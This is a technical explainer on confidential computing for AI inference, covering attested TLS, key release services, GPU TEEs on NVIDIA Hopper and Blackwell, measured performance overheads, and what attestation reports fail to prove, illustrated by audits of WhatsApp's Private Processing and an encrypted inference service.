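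These mistakes have reached real systems. According to *TLS and TEEs*, a post by the affected project Cocos AI, researchers reported in January 2026 that every current implementation that attests during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange of a connection, was open to relay attacks. Their list included Meta's Private Processing and a demonstration by the Confidential Computing Consortium. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* objects to headlines declaring confidential computing broken, because the flaw is in how these protocols combine attestation and TLS and leaves the hardware and attestation itself intact. Anjuna sells confidential computing, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the attack supports it, since the relay never forges a report or breaks into a TEE. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, now has a working group on attested TLS, which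 Sardar (2026) describes as the first in the organisation's history with formal analysis (machine-checked proofs about protocols) in its charter.

### Who checks the report?

Checking evidence requires certificates, revocation lists and expected hashes for each kind of chip, so the party holding the secret often has a separate verifier do it. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to arrange this.

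In the background-check model, the TEE sends its evidence to the key service, which forwards it to a verifier and waits for the result. The key service can also act as its own verifier. In the passport model, the TEE first sends its evidence to the verifier and receives a signed result that it can show to multiple parties. In both models, the key service applies its own policy to the result before releasing any keys.

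The AI company Cohere uses both attestation models in a service that runs its AI models in confidential virtual machines. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the customer runs a small program called a proxy, which checks the endpoint before sending any data. If the endpoint runs on AMD processors, the proxy sends a new nonce each time it fetches the endpoint's public key and appraises the processor's evidence itself. If the endpoint runs on Intel processors, Intel's attestation service checks the evidence and signs a token valid for a few minutes, which the proxy then checks.

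A background check, with a verifier that the owner runs or has chosen, seems the better fit for releasing weights. A key service needs a result only when a server starts, so it can request fresh evidence each time. A passport saves work when many users want to check the same endpoint, but the result may be slightly out of date, and everyone who accepts it has to trust whoever issued it. A verifier under the host's control would be useless in either model, because the host could approve its own machines.

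### Where should the key service run?

The same applies to the key service, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for it.

| Place | Main attraction | Who could get round the policy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host's cloud, in the owner's account | Ready-made, with built-in support for attestation policies | The host, or anyone who can edit the policy | The owner has to trust the host after all |
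| The owner's own machine | The host cannot edit the policy | The owner's administrators, or an intruder on that machine | The owner has to build a secure service and check evidence correctly |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | Nobody, if the hardware and software work as intended | The key has to survive restarts |

The host's cloud is the most convenient place to keep the decryption key, but keeping it there undoes much of the protection. Suppose the policy in the cloud's key service allows decryption only for a TEE with measurement 2cf24dba. An intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account can find the encrypted weights in cloud storage, look up which key protects them, change the policy so that the administrator can decrypt too, and ask the service to decrypt them. Stronger TEE hardware wouldn't prevent this because the attack doesn't involve the TEE.

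The host may not even need the account, because it runs the key service's software and owns the machines underneath. The policy is a software rule on the host's own computers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this placement "assurance-breaking" because a provider could bypass the policy and decrypt the weights. The arrangement still protects against an administrator who controls the inference servers but has no rights over the key service. An owner that trusts one department of a cloud company more than another may find that protection useful, but it cannot claim that the host is unable to read the weights.

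If the owner runs the key service on its own machine, the host cannot tamper with the policy. Servers must then connect to the service over an outside network, and the owner has to write software that validates attestation reports correctly. If that software accepts bad signatures, a host can run a malicious image and still pass. The owner must also keep the key service available, because new servers cannot load the model while it is down. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest deliberately keeping the service offline except when a server needs the key. They also recommend logging every decryption in all three arrangements.

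When the key service runs inside the TEE, the key is created there and never leaves, so even the owner's staff cannot copy it. RAND's two highest security levels for weights, which are meant to withstand leading state-backed attackers, effectively require this arrangement. But some TEEs based on virtual machines have no persistent secret storage, and a key in memory disappears when the machine restarts. One workaround is a TEE that never shuts down and keeps the key in its encrypted memory, but this complicates the engineering.

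Confidential AI combines elements of the last two. The model's owner gives the data key and a release policy to a key broker that runs in a confidential virtual machine of its own. The broker can then serve keys to new inference servers without involving the owner each time. The owner should presumably attest the broker before trusting it with the key, which is the original problem again, but for a much smaller program.

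### Encrypting prompts to the TEE

Releasing the weights to a TEE does not by itself protect the user's prompts. On many services, the user's encrypted connection ends at a gateway or load balancer (a machine that spreads requests over several servers), which decrypts the prompt before forwarding it to the TEE. The host can read every prompt at that point.

To keep the host from reading prompts and answers, the user's software requests a report from the TEE and checks it and the public key in it, much as the key service does. It then encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can decrypt it, and the TEE encrypts the answer before sending it back. The host can still route the messages and see how large they are, but it cannot read them. The gateway can forward the encrypted connection to the TEE without decrypting it, or it can remove an outer layer of encryption but have no key for the inner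 one. Cohere uses inner encryption, with keys that the confidential virtual machines generate and regularly replace. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a variant in which the user encrypts the prompt through a key service that lets only the approved TEE decrypt it.

*Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, describes a prototype of the user's side built at Stanford. Attesting the processor and the GPU added two to six seconds at the start of each chat, partly because the evidence had to be sent to Microsoft's and NVIDIA's attestation services. Encrypting the messages took only milliseconds. The demonstration ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, in a virtual machine whose code was not public. Users still had to trust Microsoft, because a hash of the software was of little use when they could not find out what the software did.

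The model owner wants to know that this software does not send out the weights, and the user wants to know that it does not store or forward prompts. Both can use the same attestation report, but each has to decide separately whether the measured software is acceptable.

### Two approvals for a private adapter

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes such a plan, in which the model's provider checks the TEE before sending the key to its encrypted weights, and the user checks it before sending any data. Li and colleagues built and measured a small system on the same principle. Their base model, Qwen3-0.6B, is public, but a company owns a private adapter for it. The adapter was made by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains two small matrices for each part of the model it adapts. The whole service runs on the CPU, without a GPU, inside a confidential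 virtual machine protected by Intel TDX.

The user and the adapter's owner connect separately, and each applies the same four-part test:

release = authentic evidence AND acceptable platform AND approved application AND matching connection.

The owner then sends the key to the adapter, and the user sends a prompt. Neither needs the other's permission or can see the other's secret. The service also checks a signature from each party, so a user cannot issue the owner's commands.

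For the last part of the test, the software computes a fingerprint of the connection and places it in the report:

d = SHA-512(p, n, K, s, ρ, w, H(L)).

Here p names the protocol, n is the nonce, K is the public key of the TLS connection, s identifies the session, ρ records whether the other party is the user or the owner, w names the application, and H(L) is a hash of the log of everything measured at start-up. The result is 64 bytes long, the size of the free field in a TDX report. Each party recomputes d from its own nonce and the key it sees on its own connection, so a report made for another connection or for the other party contains the wrong value. In a separate test on stored reports, Li and colleagues altered the details of this binding in 18 ways, and the verifier rejected all 18.

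They also tested a weakness that arises because the start-up measurement does not cover later changes. A program can check a model file's hash and then reopen the file to load it, and someone may have swapped the file in between. When the researchers made such a swap with the public base model, all 180 answers from a loader that reopened the file changed. A loader that used the same bytes it had checked gave the original answers all 180 times. Making the files read-only also fixed the problem. The approved software therefore has to be careful with every file it loads while running.

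The adapter is a file of about 51 MiB, and the experiments suggest why a company might guard it. The model's task was to extract hotel and restaurant bookings from 400 dialogues. With the adapter, the protected service got 60 per cent of them completely right. Without it, the base model got about 14 per cent completely right on a GPU, with three worked examples in each prompt.

The protected service produced exactly the same output for all 400 dialogues as the model run directly in the same virtual machine. It took about 0.9 per cent longer per request, but both versions ran under TDX, so this figure covers only communication and other work around the model, not the overhead of TDX itself. Opening a connection took a median of 0.14 seconds, about half of it for attestation. These results come from a very small model on one cloud machine, so they provide little evidence about the overhead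 of serving a large one.

The strictest version of Li and colleagues' policy would have stopped the service, because it required Intel's status for the platform to be "UpToDate" and the cloud machine's status was "OutOfDate". They wrote an exception for that status into the experimental policy and kept the other checks. A cloud customer cannot install the host's firmware updates, so a model owner in the same position has to either accept a platform that may have known weaknesses or not run the model there.

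## How is the protection extended to GPUs, and what does it cost?

The adapter service described above ran entirely on a CPU, which is practical for a model with 0.6 billion weights. A model with 70 billion needs GPUs, which are separate devices with their own memory, to answer at a useful speed. A confidential virtual machine protects only the CPU and the virtual machine's share of main memory. If its software decrypts the weights and copies them to an ordinary GPU, the host can read them in transit or in the GPU's memory.

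Disks and network cards are also outside the protected area, but they only store or carry data, so software can encrypt everything it sends them. A GPU has to calculate with readable weights, so the TEE has to extend to the GPU. NVIDIA first offered this in 2023 with the H100, a Hopper GPU, and its newer Blackwell chips offer it too.

NVIDIA has published only an outline of how its system works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) by recording what NVIDIA's open-source drivers did and comparing the results with the company's patents. They tested single H100s, so some of their findings may not hold for newer chips or for several GPUs working together.

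### The GPU's attestation chain

During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a secret identity key into each GPU. NVIDIA states that the key never becomes visible to software, firmware or the host. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware, the built-in software that manages the chip, to derive an attestation key. It signs its reports with the attestation key, and a chain of five certificates connects that key to NVIDIA:

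| Certificate | What it vouches for | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The attestation key; signed with the GPU's identity key | The GPU |
| Device identity | This particular GPU | The GPU |
| Provisioner | The NVIDIA authority that signs device identities | NVIDIA's driver |
| Model | A level between the provisioner and the root | NVIDIA's driver |
| Root | NVIDIA itself | The verifier's own copy |

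The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier, a program in the confidential virtual machine, ignores it because a compromised driver could supply a false root and a matching certificate chain. The verifier checks the signatures and queries an NVIDIA service to find out whether any certificate has been revoked.

It then fetches the GPU's report, which holds 64 records with hashes of firmware and settings. The report also identifies the versions of the driver and start-up firmware. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of expected hashes for those versions and compares them with the hashes in the report.

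According to NVIDIA (2025), the driver accepts work only after the attestation software or the user sets a "ready" flag. Since a user can set the flag by hand, the flag alone is poor evidence that anyone checked the GPU. A model owner should make sure the approved software image runs the check before loading any weights.

### How the weights reach the GPU

The driver in the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a shared secret, using a method that works even if the host reads all their messages. On an H100 they derive 44 separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the weights take a detour:

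1. Software in the virtual machine encrypts a piece of the weights and adds a tag that reveals tampering.
2. It places the result in a shared buffer, a stretch of ordinary memory that the host can also read.
3. The GPU copies the piece from the buffer, checks the tag and decrypts the data into a protected region of its own memory.

Results return the same way. Both ends count the messages, so the GPU rejects an old piece if the host sends it again.

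A firewall on the GPU keeps the host out of the protected region and hides most of the chip's control registers. Gu, Valdez and colleagues tried to read all 4.2 million register positions on an H100. With confidential mode on, 99.78 per cent returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA does not document the purpose of every one of these, and the researchers asked it to explain why the host needs them.

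The path that matters most here was the hardest for Gu, Valdez and colleagues to check, because CUDA, the NVIDIA software that moves weights and starts calculations, is partly closed. They saw it fetch encryption keys but could offer only "reasoned speculation" about how it protected the data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports 17,505 decryption calls, covering 8.44 GiB in total, during a copy of 8.25 GiB out of a Blackwell GPU. This suggests that bulk data does travel encrypted, although the test measured data leaving the GPU and weights are copied into it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues also found that some control information in the shared buffer was readable.

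### Why the CPU and GPU need a joint check

The GPU's report covers the GPU's firmware and settings but not the virtual machine, which holds the keys for the GPU connection and is where software first decrypts the weights. If a key service checked only the GPU, a host could attach a genuine protected GPU to an ordinary virtual machine, obtain the data key and read the weights from main memory.

Checking only the CPU leaves a different gap. A genuine virtual machine running a known image could still send decrypted weights to a GPU whose protection is off if the image does not check the GPU.

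One solution is to send both reports to the same verifier. NVIDIA offers a remote service that checks the GPU's report together with the measurements from AMD's or Intel's TEE before the owner releases any key. The approved image can also check the GPU and load the weights only if the check passes. The CPU's measurement covers the code for this check, so when the key service verifies the measurement, it also confirms that the check will run.

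The two reports must also come from connected hardware. Otherwise a host could combine a CPU report from one machine with a GPU report from another. Software in the virtual machine can prevent this by fetching the GPU report over its encrypted session with the GPU it is about to use.

Even with both checks, the GPU's protection depends on the CPU's. The virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before they reach the GPU, which it has full rights to configure. Gu, Valdez and colleagues therefore conclude that any compromise of the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. An attacker who can forge the CPU's evidence does not need to break the GPU.

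### What Blackwell adds to Hopper

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, through a shared buffer | The same, with hardware support for a direct encrypted connection |
| Weights in GPU memory | Readable, behind access controls | Probably the same |
| Traffic between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| GPUs in one confidential virtual machine | One, or all eight in a server | Up to eight |

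An H100 keeps the weights in plaintext in memory chips inside its package. The firewall blocks the host's software, but someone who opened the package and probed the memory might be able to read the weights. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) excludes such "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the system is meant to stop.

Blackwell's large data-centre chips seem to have the same weakness. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted in a B200's memory, but they studied speed and assumed the security without testing it. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA mentions memory encryption only for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with external memory chips. A model owner should therefore not rely on a B200 to encrypt its memory.

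The clearest improvement is in NVLink, NVIDIA's links between GPUs. Large models need these links because their weights do not fit on one GPU. Hopper's mode for eight GPUs, Protected PCIe, encrypts traffic to and from the CPU but leaves NVLink traffic readable. NVIDIA says it removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. The mode assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches between them to one virtual machine, so no other customer shares the links. A host that physically taps the links could still read the traffic. During inference, this traffic is mostly intermediate results, which reveal more about the prompts than about the weights.

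Blackwell has dedicated circuits to encrypt NVLink traffic, but software support came later. NVIDIA's white paper described protected groups of eight Blackwell GPUs in August 2025, while its release notes from the same month still listed a limit of one GPU per B200 virtual machine. A user later reported in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight B200s worked with encrypted links under driver version 590.

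The direct connection between CPU and GPU, which would remove the shared buffer, has taken even longer. Nertney and Mandakolathur list it as an option for Blackwell with a compatible CPU, firmware and driver. But according to the driver 590 release notes cited by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, both GPU generations still relied on the buffer. Asad and Grunseid also could not use a direct connection on their 2026 system.

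NVIDIA's next platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, is meant to extend protection from one server to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the platform encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims "near-unencrypted performance" but gives no measurements.

### How much speed does the protection cost?

Asad and Grunseid ran models on the same Intel server with and without protection, which consisted of a confidential virtual machine and the confidential mode of the B200 GPUs. Both researchers work for Confidential AI, so they have an interest in reporting a low overhead, but they also report unfavourable results.

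The main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, of which about 6 billion are active for each token. The server handled 32 requests at a time, each with 1,024 tokens of input and 2,048 of output. On eight GPUs, protection reduced the median output from 2,586 to 2,493 tokens per second, a loss of 3.6 per cent. The loss was 2.8 per cent in a second session on eight GPUs, and 1.5 per cent on four GPUs.

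These medians come from five runs with protection and five without. Single runs were much less reliable. Two comparisons with identical settings on eight GPUs gave losses of 1.1 and 4.8 per cent, so small differences between the other results may be noise.

NVIDIA published its own measurements for the B300, a later Blackwell GPU, running the 397-billion-weight model Qwen3.5. It advertises "up to 98%" of unprotected performance. The measured results range from 92.5 to 99 per cent, depending on the length of the input and the number of simultaneous requests.

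| Hardware and model | Requests at once | Input / output tokens | Loss of throughput | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B200, MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 | 1,024 / 2,048 | 2.8–3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 4 B200, MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 | 1,024 / 2,048 | 1.5% | Same |
| 8 B200, MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 | 1,024 / 256 | 14.4% | Same |
| 8 B200, MiniMax-M2.7 | 16 | 32,768 / 2,048 | None measurable | Same |
| 1 B200, Qwen3-8B, standard software | 64 | Not stated | 38.9% | Same |
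| 1 B200, Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | 1–32 | 1,024 / 256 | Under 1% | Same |
| B300, Qwen3.5-397B | 4–256 | 1,024 / 1,024 | 2.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| B300, Qwen3.5-397B | 4–256 | 8,192 / 1,024 | 1.0–3.6% | Same |

A throughput loss of a few per cent therefore looks realistic for a large model on Blackwell if the operator uses adapted software, as NVIDIA did in its tests, and the answers are fairly long. An operator who switches on confidential mode without adapting the software may lose a third of the throughput or more.

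The Hopper measurements are now mainly of historical interest. Encrypted transfers between CPU and GPU on the first H100s ran at only about 4 GB per second. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), an early benchmark study, nevertheless introduced the technology as having a minimal performance penalty, citing a paper by NVIDIA's engineers. Systems with several Hopper GPUs also had to leave the links between the GPUs unencrypted to maintain their speed. Even then, NVIDIA warned of slowdowns of up to 10 per cent with one version of its communication library, a problem it fixed in the next version.

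### Why small jobs and heavy traffic suffer most

The GPU computes at almost full speed because it works on decrypted data. Communication causes the delays, some of which are equally long for small and large jobs.

To produce the next token for each user, the CPU may start well over a hundred small GPU programs, called kernels. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per kernel launch without protection and 15.7 with it, because each instruction now passes through an encrypted control channel. The added time is roughly

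extra time per step = number of launches × 12.25 microseconds.

In a test with the 9-billion-weight model Qwen3.5-9B and eight simultaneous requests, the server made about 185 launches per step. At 12.25 microseconds of added delay per launch, that comes to about 2.27 milliseconds. The step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection, so the delay made it about 50 per cent longer, and throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. If a larger batch of requests had made the unprotected step 15 milliseconds long, the same delay would have made it only about 15 per cent longer.

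The formula is only a rough guide. In an artificial test with 181 separate launches, it predicted an extra 2.2 milliseconds, but the measured difference was 3.7 milliseconds. Launches were also slower, at about 31 microseconds each, when all eight GPUs were in one protected group.

Operators can avoid most of this delay with CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of kernels so that the CPU can submit them together. In the artificial test, recording the whole step reduced the extra time from 3.7 milliseconds to 0.09.

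Standard software can lose more time when it copies each new token back to the CPU. Normally the GPU starts the next step during the copy. In confidential mode the copy blocks the program that schedules the work, so the GPU has to wait. This caused the 38.9 per cent loss with Qwen3-8B. Moving the copy to a separate worker almost eliminated the loss in later tests, so the loss depends heavily on the software version.

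Large transfers between CPU and GPU have a different bottleneck. Only about one CPU core encrypts data for each GPU at a time, which limits transfers to roughly 10 GB per second. Adding threads did not help, and with 16 threads the speed into the GPU fell to 5.4 GB per second. Asad and Grunseid report 51.6 GB per second without protection, and they measured 3.5 GB per second in one protected test.

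Loading the weights of the 140 GB model from the earlier examples would take about 14 seconds at 10 GB per second, or 40 at the slowest of these speeds, compared with less than 3 without protection. This delay hardly matters if the weights then stay on the GPU for days. But some servers keep part of the model or the KV cache in main memory and fetch it as needed. Fetching 1 GB would take about 100 milliseconds, several times as long as a typical generation step, instead of 19.

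On Blackwell, encryption also slows traffic between GPUs. When several GPUs share each layer, they have to combine their partial results before continuing. Encryption reduced the speed of one common way of exchanging these results from 185 to 156 GB per second, and of another from 149 to 130. Asad and Grunseid list both as losses of 10 per cent, but the losses calculated from these speeds are 16 and 13 per cent.

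The GPUs exchange the most data at once while processing the prompt. Generating the answer takes many more steps, but each involves little traffic. When the answer is short, the overhead from processing the prompt is spread over fewer steps, which explains the 14.4 per cent loss for answers of 256 tokens. Using fewer GPUs reduces the traffic, if the model fits on them.

Models that need several servers may lose much more performance. Confidential mode blocks the usual direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, so data must pass through the CPUs and their encrypted buffers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this case, and the low losses on one server may not apply to it.

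### The cost in GPU hours

For a service that uses N GPUs and produces T tokens per second, the GPU time per million output tokens is

GPU hours = N × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × T).

In the main test on eight GPUs, this gives:

- **Without protection:** 8 × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × 2,586) = 0.859 GPU hours.
- **With protection:** 8 × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × 2,493) = 0.891 GPU hours.

The difference is about 0.032 GPU hours, or just under two minutes on one GPU. At an assumed 4 dollars per GPU hour, protection would add about 13 cents per million output tokens. With answers of only 256 tokens, throughput fell from 1,701 to 1,456 tokens per second, and the same calculation gives an extra 0.22 GPU hours, or 88 cents, per million tokens.

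The number of GPUs can affect GPU time per token far more than the encryption does. The protected service produced 2,420 tokens per second on four GPUs, or 0.459 GPU hours per million tokens, which is little more than half of what the unprotected service used on eight GPUs.

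## What does a valid attestation report leave unproved?

An attestation report identifies the software that started in a TEE but does not show whether that software keeps secrets. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) traces this point to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble, who observed that a program's hash only identifies it and does not guarantee anything about what it does.

Suppose an inference server decrypts each prompt inside the TEE, answers it, and then writes the prompt to a log on the host's disk. The hardware measures this server correctly, the signature is valid, the nonce is fresh, and the TLS key matches the connection. The measurement is on the approved list because whoever approved the program overlooked the line that writes the log. Every check described so far passes, and the host reads the prompts from its own disk. A model loader with one extra line could leak the decrypted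 weights in the same way.

Attestation therefore replaces trust in the host with trust in a program. This helps because an outsider can inspect a program but not an administrator's intentions. But the inspection is only useful if the inspected program is the one that runs, and real systems have failed to ensure this at several points.

### What enters after the measurement

WhatsApp's Private Processing summarises users' messages in confidential virtual machines so that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, cannot read them. The security company Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them high severity (Trail of Bits, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

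One issue was that the system loaded environment variables, settings that a program reads when it starts, after the hardware had taken the measurement. A variable called LD_PRELOAD makes Linux load extra code into a program, so an insider at Meta could have used it to copy every message to another server without changing the attestation report. Meta now allows only certain characters in these settings and rejects dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD.

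The ACPI tables tell an operating system what devices the machine has. A hostile hypervisor could also have added a fake device to these tables and had the virtual machine grant it access to protected memory. Meta wrote a new bootloader that checks the tables, and any tampering now changes the measurement.

Trail of Bits concludes that software in a TEE should either measure an input or treat it as hostile and check it. Measuring is safer, but someone has to approve a new hash after every change. Checking avoids this but depends on the developer anticipating every dangerous value.

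Some information in a report also needs a second source. WhatsApp's client used to read the firmware's patch level from the attestation report, where the firmware itself supplies it. An attacker who had compromised old firmware could therefore claim a newer version. The client now takes the patch level from an AMD-signed certificate. Before the launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones open.

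Software can also measure files when programs access them. Imamura describes a Linux subsystem, the Integrity Measurement Architecture, that hashes each of these files and adds the hash to a log. Each entry also updates a protected register, so nobody can remove an entry without detection. The verifier must then decide which logged files are acceptable, which is probably a lot of work for a full operating system.

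File hashes do not reveal an attack on a program that is already running. If the server has a bug in the code that reads incoming messages, the host may be able to send a malformed message that overwrites part of the server's memory without changing the launch measurement. In *EXIA*, Huang, Kao and colleagues propose hashing everything that enters the application, in order. A more privileged part of the TEE keeps this hash, so a compromised application cannot rewrite it. The user hashes the inputs they sent in the same way and compares the results. A mismatch means the host added or changed something.

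In tests with two small image-recognition models, this slowed inference by 0.5 to 18.3 per cent, depending on the model and batch size. The main limitation is that the verifier must know all the inputs. That could work for a private endpoint with one customer, but users of a shared endpoint do not know one another's prompts.

The weights usually arrive after the launch measurement as well, so users cannot tell from that measurement alone which model is answering. Andrew Miller's public registry, *Is private inference real yet?*, tests attested inference services every day. It records that on 5 May 2026 a client program requested DeepSeek-V3.1 from the provider NEAR AI and was served a Qwen model instead. The program detected the substitution only because it compared the two names. Imamura suggests a stronger check, in which the measured server hashes the weights as it loads them and includes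 the hash in its attestation evidence. Users can then tell whether the model has changed, but they cannot judge a secret model's quality from its hash.

### From audited source to running program

A valid attestation report doesn't prove that the compiled program measured by the hardware was built from the source code that auditors read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party audit the source of the software in the TEE. The model owner gives up little by allowing this, because the loader contains no secrets. However, a host that compiles the software could add a function that leaks the weights, and a model owner that compiles it could add one that leaks the prompts.

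The usual remedy is a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces exactly the same program. One party publishes the program, and the others build it themselves and compare the results. Compiling the code, making the container image and packaging it for the TEE all have to be reproducible. Even Meta had not fully achieved this for WhatsApp when Trail of Bits published its findings.

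As fallbacks, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, or using a program that a trusted third party has built and checked. In 2025, Hugenroth and colleagues introduced a newer option, the attestable build, which runs the compiler inside a TEE. The TEE then signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the measurement of the finished program. This works even if the build is not reproducible, but the verifier has to trust the compiler and the other build tools.

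Reproducible builds also depend on the build tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 demonstration in which a build process downloaded its tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. If every party used the same malicious compiler, their builds could match and all contain the same hidden leak.

A label that names the source code is weaker evidence than any of these methods. Phala, which operates TEEs for inference services, includes such labels in its gateway's attestation reports but warns in its documentation that the workload declares them itself and that they are "not a trust root". To enforce the use of reviewed software, a client needs a list of approved configurations from an independent source.

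### Certifying software that stays secret

Some owners will not show their source code to anyone. A verifier can then confirm that a program with a certain hash is running, but has to take the developer's word for what it does. Imamura proposes to replace the developer's word with two certificates from TEEs:

1. A builder in a TEE receives the secret source code S and the build settings C. It produces a program with measurement m and signs the values H(S), H(C) and m, where H is a hash function.
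2. An auditor in a TEE receives the same code and settings and runs a set of tests. It signs H(S), H(C), the test configuration and the verdict.
3. The endpoint attests its own measurement in the usual way. The verifier accepts it if the measurement equals m and both certificates contain the same H(S) and H(C).

The verifier learns the hashes, the test configuration and the verdict, but never sees the code. The builder and auditor must be open to inspection, because otherwise the verifier would just be trusting two more secret programs.

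The certificate proves that the tests ran and gave the stated result, but how strong that evidence is depends on the tests. A formal proof can establish a property under stated assumptions, whereas fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, shows only that no failure occurred during that run.

The developer can also hide unfavourable results. If a leaky program has a 10 per cent chance of passing a randomised test, a developer who runs 20 independent tests has about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of passing at least one, and can show the verifier only a passing certificate. Imamura therefore advises verifiers to specify which audits they require. For randomised tests, verifiers should presumably choose the random seed as well.

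Imamura's prototype produced genuine certificates for Python scripts, using a syntax check and a standard tool that searches for security flaws. It did not test the whole chain from build to running endpoint, and it provides no evidence that such a tool would find a leak deliberately hidden in an inference server.

The audit may also miss a library that the program loads only at runtime. If the manufacturer revokes the firmware version the auditor ran on, the developer has to repeat the audit on an updated machine. Imamura also recommends a neutral host for the builder and auditor, because a developer with physical access to the machine might steal its attestation key and forge certificates.

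The same approach can certify a model's behaviour without revealing its weights. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which the model's developer sends encrypted weights to a TEE and an auditor sends an encrypted benchmark. Neither sees what the other sent, so the developer can't train the model on the test questions. The TEE runs the benchmark and publishes a signed result with the hashes of the model and the test. Users can later check that their answers come from the audited model.

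Schnabl and colleagues tested the idea with Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on CPUs. They reduced the weights to 4 bits each to save memory. They ran 500 prompts per benchmark and compared the results with those from unprotected machines.

| | Protected CPU, 4-bit weights | Unprotected CPU, 4-bit weights | Unprotected GPU, 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
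| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper says its protected system costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but the paper's own prices show that this ratio is for the unprotected CPU. The protected CPU cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect confidential GPUs to cut the overhead to as little as five times. The small losses measured on Blackwell GPUs suggest the overhead could be even lower, at least for models that fit on one server.

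The protocol also lets a developer audit the 4-bit copy and serve the original model, with a certificate that the copy was made from the original. This is a weak point because the certificate does not show that the two behave alike. The GPU version scored 7.5 percentage points higher on MMLU, though it also differed in other settings. The toxicity rates correspond to 12 and 13 answers out of 500, a difference far too small to show which version is safer.

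### Approvals that outlive their reasons

Suppose an approved software image has a flaw that lets the host run its own code inside the TEE. The model owner fixes the flaw and adds the new image's hash to the key release policy. If the old hash stays in the policy, the host can start the old image, pass attestation, exploit the flaw and obtain the key to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack. The host can easily prepare for it by keeping a copy of the old image, which is not secret.

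The owner can prevent the attack by removing old hashes promptly, but this only stops future releases of the key. A host that has already used the flaw to obtain the key can still decrypt its copy of the weights, even if the owner re-encrypts them with a new key. Removing a hash also prevents any server still using the old image from reloading the model after a restart, so an owner may be tempted to wait until every server has the new version.

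Anyone who can edit the policy can also decrypt the weights, as in the earlier example of the cloud key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could gain this power by deceiving an administrator, breaking into a workstation, stealing an access token or recruiting an insider.

One remedy is separation of duties, which requires one person to propose a change and another to approve it. A single stolen account then cannot make a change, but two insiders can still collude. Separation of duties also offers no protection if the host runs the key service.

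Publishing every change makes abuse easier to detect. NEAR AI records new software configurations on a public blockchain. A client called Hermes does not connect to a new configuration until its maintainers have reviewed and accepted it. Without such a client, a public record might reveal a malicious change only after it had caused harm.

A policy can also be left empty. *Is private inference real yet?* lists a setting in NEAR AI's gateway that is meant to restrict which software the machines behind it can run. The setting was blank in May 2026, so the gateway accepted any confidential virtual machine of the right type with up-to-date firmware.

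### An audit of a complete service

The company Venice sells access to AI models and offers encrypted inference. In August 2026 Bednar, an independent developer who wrote one of the client programs for this service, spent a few days testing what its attestation chain proved (*Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*).

His program encrypts the prompt on the user's computer. Venice's machines carry only the encrypted text to a gateway that Phala runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine. The gateway decrypts the prompt and forwards it to a router in another TEE, and the router passes it to a machine with GPUs.

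The checks on the first part of the chain succeeded. Bednar's client checked the gateway's evidence against Intel's certificates and encrypted the prompt to the key in that evidence. The gateway's code then checked the router's evidence and tied the connection to the router's key. It also signed a receipt containing a hash of the router's evidence. Bednar downloaded that evidence and verified it himself.

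He also found that much of the system lay outside what the evidence could prove. He posted a summary under his first name on the social network Nostr, where Juraj (2026) ranks six gaps:

| Gap | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The gateway's start-up script can install a key for remote login with full rights. Attestation does not show whether it did. | Someone may be able to log in and read every prompt. |
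| Nobody measures the serving software on the GPU machine. | That software could write prompts to a log. |
| If the router fails its check, the gateway records the failure but forwards the prompt anyway. | The user finds out only after the prompt has gone. |
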